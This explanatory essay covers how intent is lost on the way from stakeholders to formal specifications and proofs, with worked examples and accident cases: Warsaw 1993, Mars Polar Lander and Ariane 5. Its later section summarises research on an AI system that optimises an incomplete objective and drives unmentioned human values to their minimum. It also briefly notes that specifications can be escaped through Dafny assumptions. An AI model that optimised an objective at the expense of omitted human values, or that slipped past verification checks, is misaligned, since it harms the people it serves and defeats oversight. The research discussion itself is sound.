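# How Intent Is Lost Between Stakeholders and Formal Specifications, and What Language Models Change

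## Intent, requirements, specifications and proof

A formal specification states, in a language with exact mathematical meaning, what a system must do. Engineers write formal specifications for software whose failure could kill people or cost a lot of money, because a computer can then help prove that the program meets its specification on every possible input. But a program that meets its specification can still do something nobody wanted if the people who wrote the specification left something out or got something wrong. Language models can now turn ordinary language into formal specifications, which could make such mistakes rarer, more common, or harder to see.

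### From what people want to what a machine does

Stakeholders are the people whose needs a system should serve or whose safety depends on it. Their intent is what they want the system to bring about, including things they would never think to say. Analysts try to discover this intent through elicitation, using methods such as interviewing people and watching them work. They write down what they learn as requirements. Someone turns the requirements into a specification, and a programmer (or, increasingly, a language model) turns the specification into a program.

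*What are requirements?* (Easterbrook, 2004), a draft textbook chapter, follows the software engineer Michael Jackson in distinguishing requirements from specifications, though many engineers use the terms interchangeably. A requirement states what should be true in the world once the system is in use. A specification can describe only what happens at the boundary between the machine and the world, namely what the machine can sense and do.

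Jackson's example is reverse thrust, which slows an aircraft after landing and is very dangerous in the air. The requirement is that reverse thrust should be available only while the aircraft is moving on the runway. The control software cannot sense this, but it receives pulses from sensors on the wheels, so the specification is to enable reverse thrust if and only if the wheel pulses are on. Two domain assumptions, which are statements about how the world behaves whatever the system does, connect this specification to the requirement. The first is that the pulses are on exactly when the wheels are turning, and the second is that the wheels turn exactly when the aircraft is moving on the runway. If both are true, software that meets the specification also meets the requirement.

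In 1997, Pamela Zave and Jackson proposed distinguishing these statements by grammatical mood, a method the University of Waterloo also teaches its students on its *Terminology* page. Domain assumptions are in the indicative mood because they describe the world as it is with or without the machine. Requirements and specifications are in the optative mood because they express wishes. "The wheels turn only on the runway" is a factual claim that can be false, although it may look like another rule when it appears in a list of rules.

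Later steps in the chain also affect earlier ones. Easterbrook points out that a user who sees an early prototype will usually think of new things she would like it to do. Delivering the finished system also changes the situation that the analysts set out to describe. So even a specification that matched everyone's intent when it was signed can stop matching it later.

### Verification and validation

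Verification is checking that a system meets its specification, while validation is checking that the specification describes what stakeholders want. In 1984, Barry Boehm phrased verification as "am I building the product right?" and validation as "am I building the right product?", as quoted in GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems*. Usage varies a bit. Scukanec and van Gaasbeek (2011) applied both words to requirements and to products. For them, validating a product meant having representative operators use it in realistic conditions to see whether it satisfied the customer.

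Computers can take over verification because the program and the specification are both texts with exact meanings, so whether one meets the other doesn't depend on who is checking. Tests cover finitely many inputs, runtime checks cover every run that happens, and proofs cover all possible inputs. Easterbrook adds that a computer could in principle also check the step from specification to requirement, if somebody wrote the requirement and the domain assumptions precisely enough. That is hard and perhaps expensive, so engineers usually do this step by hand, if at all.

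Validation means checking whether the analysts discovered all the relevant requirements and facts about the world. No program can do this, because it would have to compare a text with something that exists only in people's heads or in the physical world, and two competent people may disagree about the answer. Jackson's second assumption, for instance, is false. In 1993 a Lufthansa aircraft touched down so lightly on a wet runway in Warsaw that reverse thrust would not engage, and even a flawless proof that the software met the wheel-pulse specification would not have helped.

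Machines can still do part of the work, such as finding odd cases for a person to review, but the person must judge them. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, a research agenda from Microsoft Research, calls the validation of specifications the central bottleneck because only the user can say whether a specification is correct. NASA tells its engineers to keep asking whether they are building the right product for users and other stakeholders, starting in the earliest phases, while a change of direction is still affordable.

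### Five ways to lose intent

Intent can go missing at any link of the chain, through five failures:

- A missing requirement is something stakeholders need that nobody wrote down. In 2018 hwayne, a user of the code-sharing site GitHub, posted a specification for removing duplicates under which every input number must appear in the output and no number may appear twice. Nothing in it rules out extra numbers, so [1,2,3,4,99] is a correct answer for [1,2,3,2,4].
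- An ambiguity is a written requirement that allows two or more readings with different consequences. "Remove duplicates" can mean keeping one copy of each number or dropping every number that repeats.
- A false domain assumption is a mistake about the world. A password lock keeps strangers out only if people keep their passwords secret, and in Easterbrook's imagined care home the residents share theirs because they can't remember them.
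- A translation error is a formal specification that does not say what the written requirement says. *claimcheck* (2026) gives the example of a requirement to remove the first element of an array and a formal version that removes the last.
- Failure to notice on review lets any of these through. Lahiri describes a specification for finding the elements that two lists share, which expert reviewers had labelled "strong". The empty list always satisfies it.

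In several of these examples, the specification is too weak, meaning that it allows unwanted behaviour. A specification can also be too strict and forbid behaviour that people want, as the wheel-pulse rule did in Warsaw.

### "Remove duplicates", worked through

Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, used an exercise from HumanEval, a popular set of Python programming tasks. The task is to remove all elements that occur more than once from a list of integers and leave the rest in order. Given [1,2,3,2,4], the programmer wants [1,3,4], with both 2s removed. Some people would expect [1,2,3,4], which keeps one 2. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (2025) lists the same exercise as ambiguous and includes the question that would settle it, which is whether to remove every copy of a duplicated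 element or keep one.

A formal specification has to pick. The usual form for a small program is a postcondition, a statement relating input to output that must hold whenever the program finishes. Write count(x, L) for the number of times x occurs in the list L. The two readings are then:

```
Keep one copy:   for every number x,
                 count(x, output) = 1 if count(x, input) ≥ 1, and 0 otherwise

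Drop repeats:    for every number x,
                 count(x, output) = 1 if count(x, input) = 1, and 0 otherwise
```

The keep-one and drop-repeats readings differ by one symbol. If each also requires the output to list its numbers in the order they first appear in the input, then [1,2,3,2,4] has only one valid output under each reading: [1,2,3,4] for keep-one and [1,3,4] for drop-repeats.

Even for a problem this small, it is easy to write a postcondition that is too weak. Endres and colleagues give two written by the language model GPT-4, one for each reading. The keep-one version requires only that the input and output contain equally many distinct numbers, so the unchanged input satisfies it, and so does [10,20,30,40]. The drop-repeats version requires only that every number in the output occur exactly once in the input, so the empty list satisfies it. Lahiri's later version also requires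 every number that occurs once in the input to appear in the output. This rules out the empty list, but [4,3,1,1] still passes.

The obvious program starts with an empty output, reads the input from left to right, and appends each number unless the output already contains it. On [1,2,3,2,4], the output grows to [1,2,3], doesn't change when the program reads the second 2, and ends as [1,2,3,4].

A proof that covers every list needs a loop invariant, a statement that remains true each time round the loop. Here, the invariant is that the output so far satisfies the keep-one postcondition for the part of the input read so far. It holds at the start, when both are empty. Suppose it holds before the program reads another number. If the number is new, the program adds it to the end of the output, so its count there goes from 0 to 1 and its position satisfies the order clause. If the output already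 contains the number, it had already appeared in the input, so the postcondition requires the same output as before, and the program leaves it unchanged. When the loop ends, the part read so far is the whole input, so the output satisfies the postcondition.

The proof has no gap in it. Anyone who wanted [1,3,4] now has a program that is provably correct and gives the wrong answer.

This has happened with a real benchmark. Exercise 572 in *sanitized mbpp*, a cleaned-up set of Google Research's beginner Python problems, is to "remove duplicate numbers". Its first test passes only if [1,2,3,2,3,4,5] becomes [1,4,5], which is the drop-repeats reading. *Towards AI-Assisted Synthesis of Verified Dafny Methods* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2024) uses versions of these problems in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The Dafny version of exercise 572 has a keep-one postcondition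 and essentially the program and invariant above, so it returns [1,2,3,4,5] for the same input. Running the original test would have exposed the mismatch. This fits the practical experience reported in *Case studies of development of verified programs with Dafny for accessibility assessment* (2023), that testing is still worth doing after a proof, but mainly as a test of the specification.

Common practice doesn't show which reading is right either. Toccata, a French research group, publishes a verified program that removes duplicates but keeps one copy. A function in the library of the proof assistant Lean also keeps one copy, the rightmost according to LeanSearch's *Erasure of duplicates in a list*, so [1,2,3,2,4] becomes [1,3,2,4]. An engineer who followed these two examples would fail both HumanEval's exercise and Google's.

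### What the formal tools do

A Dafny programmer writes the program, a precondition (what must be true of the input), a postcondition and usually the loop invariants, but does not have to write out the whole argument about the loop. As *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) explains, Dafny must then prove that the invariants hold when the loop starts, that each pass through the loop preserves them, and that they imply the postcondition when the loop ends.

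Dafny hands these obligations to a solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas can be true together and gives an example when they can. To check an invariant, the solver looks for a situation in which the invariant holds before a pass through the loop but not after it. If the solver shows that no such situation exists, the obligation is proved. If it finds one, that situation is a counterexample. For the program above and the drop-repeats postcondition, [7,7] would be a counterexample, since the output is [7] and should be empty. Solvers sometimes stop without an answer, so a correct program can fail to verify until somebody adds a stronger invariant or an intermediate step. A programmer can also avoid a proof by telling Dafny to assume the part that is hard to prove, which is why the test set-up in *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework* (2026) rejects programs that replace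 a proof obligation with an assumption.

With a proof assistant such as Lean, a person or an AI system writes the proof instead, and Lean checks that every step follows by the rules of logic. One of the smallest theorems in Lean's library is that removing duplicates from the empty list gives the empty list. Its proof is the single word "rfl", short for reflexivity, because both sides compute to the same result. Other Lean proofs contain thousands of lines of mathematics that no solver could find unaided. In either case, Lean confirms that the theorem follows from the definitions, but checking that it is the theorem people had in mind is again a matter of validation.

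Postconditions suit programs that start, compute and stop. The software in an aircraft or a lift keeps running, so its specification has to describe behaviour over time. Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for such descriptions, with symbols for "always" and "eventually". The reverse-thrust specification becomes "always, reverse thrust is available if and only if the wheel pulses are on". A specification for a lift might be "always, if someone presses the call button, then eventually the lift arrives". "Eventually" sets no deadline, so the lift would satisfy this specification however late it arrived.

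### Autoformalization and intent formalization

Autoformalization is the translation of ordinary language into a formal language by a machine, now usually a language model. Lahiri uses the word only for translating a complete text, where the goal is full fidelity to that text, and describes a broader idea called intent formalization. This is the automatic translation of what a user wants, starting from a necessarily incomplete request, into specifications that a computer can check. The specifications can be as simple as a single test ("[1,2,3,2,4] should give [1,3,4]"). They can also be assertions that the computer checks while the program runs, or Dafny-style contracts that need a proof. The most complete are written in specialised languages, and a tool can generate the program from them.

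Perfect autoformalization would eliminate translation errors, but it would not supply a requirement that is missing from the text, and a formula that faithfully renders one reading of "remove duplicates" may still be the wrong formula. Intent formalization is meant to deal with ambiguity too, and the one-line test separates the two readings, which the complete proof did not. It is less clear how much intent formalization helps with other failures. Lahiri notes that results so far concern self-contained functions. Unlike software for a runway or a care home, a function that tidies up a list assumes almost nothing about its surroundings, so false domain assumptions hardly arise.

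A lost requirement counts as misalignment when the loss makes the finished system pursue or produce something other than what the people it should serve want. If a programmer supplies the missing behaviour anyway, through common sense or luck, the specification is defective but the system is not misaligned.

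## What satisfying a specification does and does not guarantee

A proof that a program meets its specification settles one link in the chain from intent to program. In *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997), Zave and Jackson dealt with the link before it, between the specification and the requirement:

```
W, S ⊢ R
```

W stands for the domain assumptions (written K, for domain knowledge, in the 1997 paper, and D or E in other works), S for the specification and R for the requirement. The symbol ⊢ means "entails", so anyone who accepts W and S can deduce R from them by logic alone. As Zave explains on her website, the framework defines exactly when requirements work is complete. Engineers need an R that stakeholders want, a W that is true, an S that a machine can carry out by itself, and a deduction of R from W and S.

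### How the entailment works

The lift described in Jackson's *The meaning of requirements* (1997) can serve as an example. The requirement is that the car should rise to a floor and stop there. The controller can only switch the motor and read a sensor at each floor, so it can't observe the car directly. Two of the domain assumptions are that the sensor is on while the car is between 8.25 inches below the floor and 0.25 inches above it, and that the car rises another 8 inches after the motor switches off. The specification is to run the motor upwards until the sensor comes on and then switch it off. The motor therefore stops when the car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car coasts 8 inches and halts 0.25 inches below the floor, which is close enough.

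Now suppose a full car coasts only 6 inches. It stops 2.25 inches low, and somebody trips on the step. The controller did exactly what S required and the deduction is still valid, so the mistake is in W.

It is easy to make mistakes in the assumptions, because adding an assumption never breaks a proof. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, give the example of a railway crossing. The gate must be down whenever a train is in the crossing, and the specification is to lower it when a train is 200 metres away. Proving the requirement from this specification takes further assumptions, such as that the gate comes down in 10 seconds and that trains travel at less than 200 metres per 10 seconds (72 km/h). Someone would have to measure whether trains on that line really go that slowly. If the assumptions contradict each other, every requirement follows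 from them, including absurd ones. This is why van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, adds the condition that all the statements be consistent with one another.

The five failures enter the formula in different places:

| Failure | Where it enters | Would attempting the proof expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing requirement | R lacks a condition that somebody needs | No, a shorter R is easier to prove |
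| Ambiguity | A term in R, W or S has two readings | Only if the writer switches readings partway |
| False domain assumption | W | No |
| Translation error | S, or the formal version of R | Often, if only S is wrong; no, if R is wrong in the same way |
| Failure to notice on review | People's judgement of R and W | No |

This proof is best at catching translation errors, since R usually won't follow from a wrong S. But it requires formal versions of R and W, and ordinary program verification takes S as given.

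In *A core ontology for requirements*, Jureta, Mylopoulos and Faulkner object that the formula leaves out much of what stakeholders tell engineers, namely their beliefs, desires, intentions and evaluations. A building manager may prefer short waits for the lift but accept longer ones if the electricity bill falls. No single R expresses this trade-off until somebody picks a maximum wait. The formula then applies, but the engineer may have chosen that maximum without the manager.

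### The Warsaw landing

On 14 September 1993 Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320, landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. Two of the 70 people aboard died. Jackson's reverse-thrust example comes from this accident, but he simplified it. In his version, reverse thrust depends on pulses from the wheels. The official accident report, which Peter Ladkin transcribed for the University of Bielefeld (1996), lists the real conditions for each braking system once the crew has selected it:

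- Ground spoilers, the panels that rise from the wings to destroy lift, extend if both main landing gear struts are compressed or if the wheels on both sides are turning faster than 72 knots.
- Reverse thrust deploys only if both struts are compressed.
- Wheel brakes work once the wheels on both sides are turning faster than 80% of a reference speed that the brake computer calculates.

A strut is the shock absorber in a landing gear leg, and compressing one takes a load of at least 6,300 kg. The investigators were inconsistent about the wheel brakes, linking them to a speed of 72 knots in their narrative but specifically ruling that out in their description of the system. The description is probably right, since its 80% figure also appears in another account on the University of Bielefeld's site.

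So wheel rotation played no part in the condition for reverse thrust. Aquaplaning, in which tyres ride on a film of water without spinning up properly, can explain why the wheel brakes came on late but not, by itself, why the reversers stayed shut. Godfrey and colleagues present the wheel-pulse version as the reason for the crash, while Van Lamsweerde says only that the accident "might have resulted" from a false assumption about turning wheels.

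With the real condition, the example becomes:

```
R:  selected reverse thrust deploys exactly when the aircraft is on the runway
W:  both struts are compressed exactly when the aircraft is on the runway
S:  selected reverse thrust deploys exactly when both struts are compressed
```

The proof is a single substitution. Given W, we can replace "both struts are compressed" in S with "the aircraft is on the runway", which gives R.

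"Exactly when" in W combines two claims. The first is that if both struts are compressed, the aircraft is on the runway. This rules out reverse thrust in the air, and nothing at Warsaw contradicted it. The second claim, that both struts are compressed whenever the aircraft is on the runway, was false for nine seconds.

The crew had heard warnings of windshear (a sudden change of wind) and were flying about 20 knots above the recommended speed, banking right against a crosswind. The right gear touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. Four seconds later the crew set the reversers to full. But at that speed the wings were still carrying much of the weight, and the left strut didn't register the load until the aircraft was 1,525 metres along. The reversers began to move three seconds after that. The aircraft ran off the runway at 72 knots.

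The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of how much the nine-second delay mattered. Between the left gear's touchdown and the end of the runway, the aircraft slowed by about 1.9 metres per second every second. If it had slowed at that rate from its first contact, it would have stopped within the last hundred metres of runway. That margin is too thin to prove anything, especially on a wet surface, but it suggests that both the delay and the crew's speed were important. The investigators gave the crew's decisions as the cause and said that the braking design and gaps in the operations manual had affected those decisions.

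According to O'Reilly's textbook extract *Reliability requirements*, the inquiry showed that the braking software had operated as specified. The investigators found that the aircraft was serviceable, and their timeline for the spoilers and reversers fits the conditions above. The textbook's claim is therefore a reasonable inference, but not one of their findings.

The example also depends on what "on the runway" means. Jackson recommends giving every basic term a designation, which is a rule for recognising what the term refers to in the world. He partly blames a missing designation for the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, where an indicator meant to show that a valve was closed actually showed the current to the valve's electromagnet. He also shows that "flight" is a poor basic term for an airline's software, since nobody can say whether a cancelled flight is a flight or whether two aircraft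 can fly one shuttle service between them. If one wheel on the ground counts as "on the runway", W was false for those nine seconds at Warsaw, and the fault was a false domain assumption. If both wheels must be down, W was much closer to the truth, and the fault was a missing requirement, because R offered the pilots less than they needed.

Godfrey and colleagues list three repairs for a failed entailment, all of which were available here. Engineers could change S so that one compressed strut is enough to allow reverse thrust, at the risk of deploying it during a bounce. They could weaken R so that reverse thrust may arrive some seconds late. Or they could add to W that crews land slowly and level. Van Lamsweerde calls that kind of assumption an expectation, meaning behaviour the system needs from people but can't enforce. Expectations can drift without any change to the software. In windshear,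 Lufthansa's manual allowed crews to add up to 20 knots to their approach speed, whereas Airbus's allowed 15. Any of the repairs would give a valid proof, so the choice depends on which risk people would rather accept.

### Too weak and too strict

Warsaw's reverse-thrust rule was too strict because it forbade something the pilots wanted. The previous section's postconditions for removing duplicates were too weak. We can define both terms exactly using sets. Let I be the set of behaviours that stakeholders intend and A the set that the formula allows. For a simple program, a behaviour is an input-output pair.

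```
too weak:    some behaviour is in A but not in I
too strict:  some behaviour is in I but not in A
```

A formula can be both at once. It is correct if it is neither, which means that A and I are the same set.

*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a specification that is too weak and one that is too strict. The task is to find the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, and to return −1 if there is none. Positions count from 0, so the right answer for [6,0,1,2,3] is 1. One formula, written by a language model, accepts every right answer but also accepts −1 for every list, so it is too weak. A buggy program that misses the drop from 6 to 0 returns −1 and passes. Another formula requires the answer to be a position where the numbers drop. It is too strict, because no answer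 satisfies it for [1,2,3], where the right answer is −1.

Papers on this subject usually call these properties "soundness" and "completeness", but they differ on which is which. Dai and colleagues call a specification sound if it allows only intended behaviour (it isn't too weak) and complete if it allows all intended behaviour (it isn't too strict). Lahiri's 2026 agenda uses the two words the other way round.

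A solver can compare two formulas, but Lahiri (2024) points out in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* that no algorithm can compare A with I.

The definitions assume that I exists. For an ambiguous request, Dai and colleagues take I to be whatever reading the user has in mind, but a user may never have thought about lists with no drop in them, and two users may disagree. I think the definitions still work as long as people apply them to one behaviour at a time. Someone who couldn't describe all of I can still say that −1 is the wrong answer for [6,0,1,2,3].

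### Smith's argument about models

Writing W down lets a proof cover more of the world, but Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, argued in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) that a proof can never cover all of it. He wrote the paper for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war and began with a false alarm. In October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a massive Soviet missile attack because its radar had picked up the rising moon.

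Smith's argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can program a computer to deal with the world in all its detail. People first make a model, which picks out a few kinds of object and property and ignores everything else.
2. They write both the specification and the program in terms of that model.
3. A proof of correctness compares the program with the specification, so it shows that two descriptions agree. It doesn't compare either of them with the world.
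4. The computer, however, acts in the world itself, where everything that the model left out is still present.
5. Therefore a program that somebody has proved correct may still fail to do what people intended.

The model used at Thule accounted for missiles but not for the moon, whose echoes also fit the specification. Proving that the software reported every echo of the specified kind would therefore have proved that it would report echoes from the moon.

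In Zave and Jackson's terms, W is the part of the model that somebody has written down. Adding "no other large object reflects the radar" to W would make an unstated assumption explicit, so an astronomer could object to it. But W is itself a description, so Smith's argument applies to it too. Jackson accepts this, writing that any general statement about the physical world may have an unlimited number of exceptions, and that a claim about a system can be no more accurate than the mapping from its terms to reality.

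Smith's conclusion was narrower than the claim that proofs are worthless. Bridges are a fair counterexample to that claim, because designers also calculate with models, as Smith recognised people do when they decide anything, and we still drive over the bridges they design. But people trust bridge calculations because of a long record of bridges, and a new kind of system, such as an early-warning network that has never operated during a real attack, has no such record. Godfrey and colleagues similarly distinguish proving things about a model, which takes mathematics, from showing that the model is right, which takes observation.

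A better reply, I think, is that proof makes the remaining doubt smaller and easier to search. If the program meets S, and W and S entail R, then a failure has to come from W, from R, or from the hardware and tools that run and check the program. People can then go through W line by line. Van Lamsweerde describes a method called obstacle analysis, which takes an assumption, negates it, and looks for circumstances that would make the negation true. His example is a car that releases its handbrake automatically. The argument for its safety runs through a chain of equivalences:

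```
handbrake released  ↔  engine speed rising
engine speed rising  ↔  accelerator pressed
accelerator pressed  ↔  driver wants to start
```

The middle line is false if engine speed rises when nobody is touching the accelerator, as it can when the air conditioning switches on. On a hot day, the car could then release its own handbrake while the driver has no intention of moving.

Obstacle analysis revealed that problem because somebody had written the middle line down and somebody knew how air conditioning affects an engine. It can't be used to check an assumption that nobody noticed making. So Smith is right that no proof can eliminate the gap, but how much of W is written down matters a great deal. The amount of W also matters. A self-contained function has hardly any, so the main danger is that R isn't what the user wanted. Jackson, in *Engineering and Software Engineering*, suspects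 that most failures of critical software come from something other than a program breaking its formal specification, a claim that can be tested against defect records.

### When a system optimises an objective with something missing

A programmer who understands the purpose of a weak specification can still write a program that does the right thing. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, 2020) studies a system without that understanding, which is given an objective that omits some of what people value and pushes that objective as high as it can.

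In their model, L numbers describe the state of the world, and each number is an attribute that people value. The main assumptions are these:

```
what people value:        U(s1, ..., sL), which rises when any attribute rises
what resources permit:    C(s1, ..., sL) ≤ 0, where C also rises when any attribute rises
the system's objective:   V(s1, ..., sJ), with J < L, which rises when any of its attributes rises
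```

Each attribute also has a minimum value. The assumption about C means that increasing any attribute uses resources that could have gone to another.

When the system finishes optimising, every attribute that V omits is at its minimum, even though V does not penalise them. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, lowering it a little would free some resources and leave V unchanged. The system could then increase V by using those resources on an attribute that V includes.

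In a small example with made-up numbers, two attributes, x and y, can add up to at most 10, and neither can fall below 1. People value x times y, but the objective includes only x.

| Stage | x | y | Value to people (x × y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| The system has used the spare resources | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| The system has also taken resources from y | 7 | 3 | 21 |
| The system can raise x no further | 9 | 1 | 9 |

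The incomplete objective works well at first, and someone who stopped watching at 25 would consider it a success. But by the end, people are worse off than if they had never switched the system on. If the minimum for y were 0.1, the final value would be 0.99.

But the harm depends on what people value. If they valued x plus y, the total would have risen from 7 to 10, so leaving out y would have done them no harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell work out when optimising an incomplete objective drives total value arbitrarily low. Roughly, there must be something people can't do without, however much they get of everything else, as aircraft passengers can't do without safety.

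They also propose two remedies. The first is to let the objective refer to the whole state and tell the system to keep the omitted attributes unchanged. In the example, the system then raises x to 5, leaves y at 5, and stops at a value of 25. The second is to let people change the objective as the system runs. Somebody who notices that y has dropped to 3 can tell the system to raise y for a while, which takes the value from 21 to 25. More generally, people can keep directing resources to whichever attribute currently adds the most value per unit of resource.

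Holding y steady works only if y is in the system's description of the world, and a requirement that nobody thought of probably isn't. The other remedy, changing the objective, works only if somebody sees y falling and can still do something about it. At Warsaw the crew could see that the aircraft wasn't slowing, but they could not override the lock on the spoilers and reversers.

The assumption about resources is the easiest to dispute, because the things people value often support each other. A lift company that cares only about how many passengers it carries still has to maintain its lifts, because broken lifts carry nobody. The theorem doesn't cover that case. But the company has a reason to do more maintenance only while it increases the number of passengers carried. A company that optimized hard enough for passenger numbers would stop at that point, whatever the passengers preferred.

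It is less obvious that the theorem applies to formal specifications at all, since a program either meets a specification or doesn't, and gets no credit for exceeding it. The pressure to optimize has to come from how people choose the program. If a company asks for the cheapest or fastest program that meets S, everything S leaves out becomes an omitted attribute. For example, the previous section mentioned a specification for finding the elements two lists share that the empty list always satisfies. No program that meets this specification is cheaper than one that always returns the empty list.

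### Incomplete contracts

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) compares objectives for AI systems to contracts. A contract can't cover everything, because nobody foresees every circumstance, drafting costs money, and a court can't enforce a term if it can't tell whether somebody has broken it. The paper argues that people who write AI objectives face much the same obstacles, so those objectives are normally incomplete too, and better drafting won't eliminate the gaps.

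They take two lessons from this literature. One concerns how strongly to reward what the contract mentions. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that if an employer can measure only part of a job, a large bonus for that part draws effort away from the rest, and a flat wage can be better. This is close to the omitted-attributes result, with a worker in place of the system. It suggests optimising less hard, a remedy that is not among Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's two.

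The other lesson is that contracts work despite their gaps because people fill them with common sense and shared norms. If an employer pays somebody to carry boxes across a room and a vase is in the way, the worker walks around it even though the contract doesn't mention vases. If people fill a gap badly, a court may decide what the contract implied. A robot rewarded for moving boxes has no common sense, shared norms or courts to fill the gaps in its reward. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want AI systems that can learn and apply the norms people use to fill such gaps.

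Language models have weakened one part of this contrast, since their training data covers a large share of human writing, including a great deal about not breaking vases. A model could therefore supply the unwritten term when it turns a request into a specification or writes a program to satisfy one. The verifier can't, because it applies only the written terms, which is why people trust its answer. So common sense can fill a gap only before the proof starts, and somebody then has to check that the stakeholders would have agreed to the added term. Courts are a poor guide for that check, because they usually settle what a contract meant after something has gone wrong. That is tolerable for a late delivery of boxes, since the loser can pay compensation.

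## Accident investigations and project defect records

Accident investigators, like courts, start from a failure. In two spacecraft losses of the 1990s, as at Warsaw, the software did what its specification required. The investigators recorded in unusual detail how the specification came to omit what people wanted.

### Mars Polar Lander

Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999, and nobody heard from it again. JPL, the NASA laboratory that managed the mission, concluded in its *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) that the software probably shut down the descent engines while the lander was still about 40 metres above the ground.

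Each of the three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown or the lander could tip over, so the software stopped them as soon as one leg signalled contact. But the legs stayed folded during the flight and sprang open about 1,500 metres up, while the lander was still on its parachute. The jolt could make a sensor falsely signal touchdown, usually for 5 to 33 milliseconds.

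JPL gives the software's logic as a flow chart, which amounts to this:

```
every 10 milliseconds, for each leg:
    last = current
    current = the sensor's reading
    if last and current are both "touchdown":   touched = true
    if touched and healthy and enabled:         stop the engines

once, when the radar detects the ground 40 metres below:
    for each leg, if last and current are both "touchdown":   healthy = false
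    enabled = true
```

At the start, `touched` and `enabled` are false and `healthy` is true. Suppose a leg springs open and its sensor gives a false signal for 25 milliseconds. The software reads the sensor every 10 milliseconds, so it gets at least two touchdown readings in a row and sets `touched` to true. `touched` stays true after the signal ends. About a minute later, the radar detects the ground 40 metres below, and the software checks the sensor. The sensor now correctly reads "no touchdown", so `healthy` stays true and `enabled` becomes true. All three variables are now true, so the engines stop. The lander, already descending at 13 metres per second, falls to the ground, hitting it at 20 to 22 metres per second.

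Engineers had foreseen false signals. The requirements for the whole spacecraft included a sentence that forbade using the sensor data until the lander was 12 metres above the surface, a height they later changed to 40 metres. The sentence was meant to protect against failed sensors and momentary signals, though it mentioned neither. Engineers copied all of the touchdown requirements except that sentence into the specification for the flight software.

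The flight software satisfied every clause that did reach its specification. In temporal logic, the difference between what the specification required and what the engineers wanted comes down to a few words:

```
Specified:  always, if the engines stop, some sensor marked good
            has read "touchdown" twice in a row

Wanted:     always, if the engines stop, some sensor marked good
            has read "touchdown" twice in a row since the 40-metre mark
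```

A proof against the specified version would have succeeded, but an attempt to prove the wanted version would have produced a counterexample in which a leg gives a false signal at 1,500 metres. Engineers fixed the fault for the next lander by adding one line that sets `touched` to false in every cycle before the software compares the two readings.

The project team had several chances to notice the problem. A test on 16 June 1997 showed the false signals. Two weeks later, reviewers went through the touchdown code without considering the false signals, and the engineer responsible for the sensors wasn't at the meeting. In June 1998, technicians deployed the legs with the flight software running, but the sensors couldn't register anything because they were miswired due to an error in a drawing. The technicians corrected the wiring and pushed up on the footpads to check it, but they didn't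 repeat the deployment. Testers tried a sensor stuck on "touchdown", which the health check catches. They didn't try a brief false signal, because the unit tests checked the written software requirements and the sentence was no longer among them.

Shortly before the landing, a team of more than 50 senior engineers drew up a fault tree of ways it could fail. The tree included a premature touchdown signal, but the contractor's description of the software reassured the team. The fault was discovered when an engineer testing the next lander pressed the touchdown button too early, let go, and was surprised to see the engines stop before landing.

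The loss involved more than one of the five failures. Dropping the sentence was a kind of translation error, although both documents were in English. The sentence was also ambiguous. If "use" meant acting on the data, the software complied, since it only stored the readings until the lander reached 40 metres. Nobody had written down that a signal caused by the legs opening must not count as a landing. So restoring the sentence might not have been enough unless somebody also wrote a test for it.

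The lander sent no data during its descent, so investigators had to infer the cause. JPL had little doubt about it. In each of two later deployment tests on the next lander, at least one leg gave a false signal long enough to stop the engines. Still, SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* includes the caveat that no flight data corroborate the finding, and the board couldn't rule out other causes, such as an unsurvivable landing site. The documents and the code directly show the gap between requirement and software, whatever caused the loss.

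### Ariane 5

The evidence for Ariane 5 is much stronger, since investigators had flight data and recovered the equipment that failed. On its first flight, on 4 June 1996, the rocket veered off course after less than 40 seconds, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to a function that the rocket didn't need.

Two identical units on Ariane 5, one active and one on standby, measured the rocket's orientation and movement. Their software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. Before launch, an alignment function worked out which way was down and which way was north, assuming that the rocket was standing still. On Ariane 4, this function kept running for 50 seconds after the unit switched to flight mode. If the countdown stopped in its last few seconds, this let the launch team resume without repeating the alignment, which took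 at least 45 minutes. The feature proved useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 prepared for launch differently and didn't need the feature, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software.

On the first flight, the following happened:

1. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4. A value related to that speed, the horizontal bias, therefore grew far larger than anyone had expected.
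2. The alignment software tried to convert the horizontal bias from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. The conversion caused an error.
3. The specification required a unit to respond to any such error by reporting a failure and shutting down its processor. The standby unit did this first, and the active unit did it within one data cycle, 72 milliseconds long.
4. The active unit sent out diagnostic data. The main computer interpreted them as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.
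5. The rocket turned sharply into the airflow, the boosters tore away, and the self-destruct system fired, as it should have.

The Board wrote that the supplier "was only following the specification given to it". The specification relied on two false domain assumptions: that the horizontal bias would stay small, as it had on Ariane 4, and that errors come from random hardware faults. If the second had been true, shutting down a faulty unit would have been sensible, because the other unit would almost certainly have been healthy. But both units ran the same program on nearly the same data, so they failed together.

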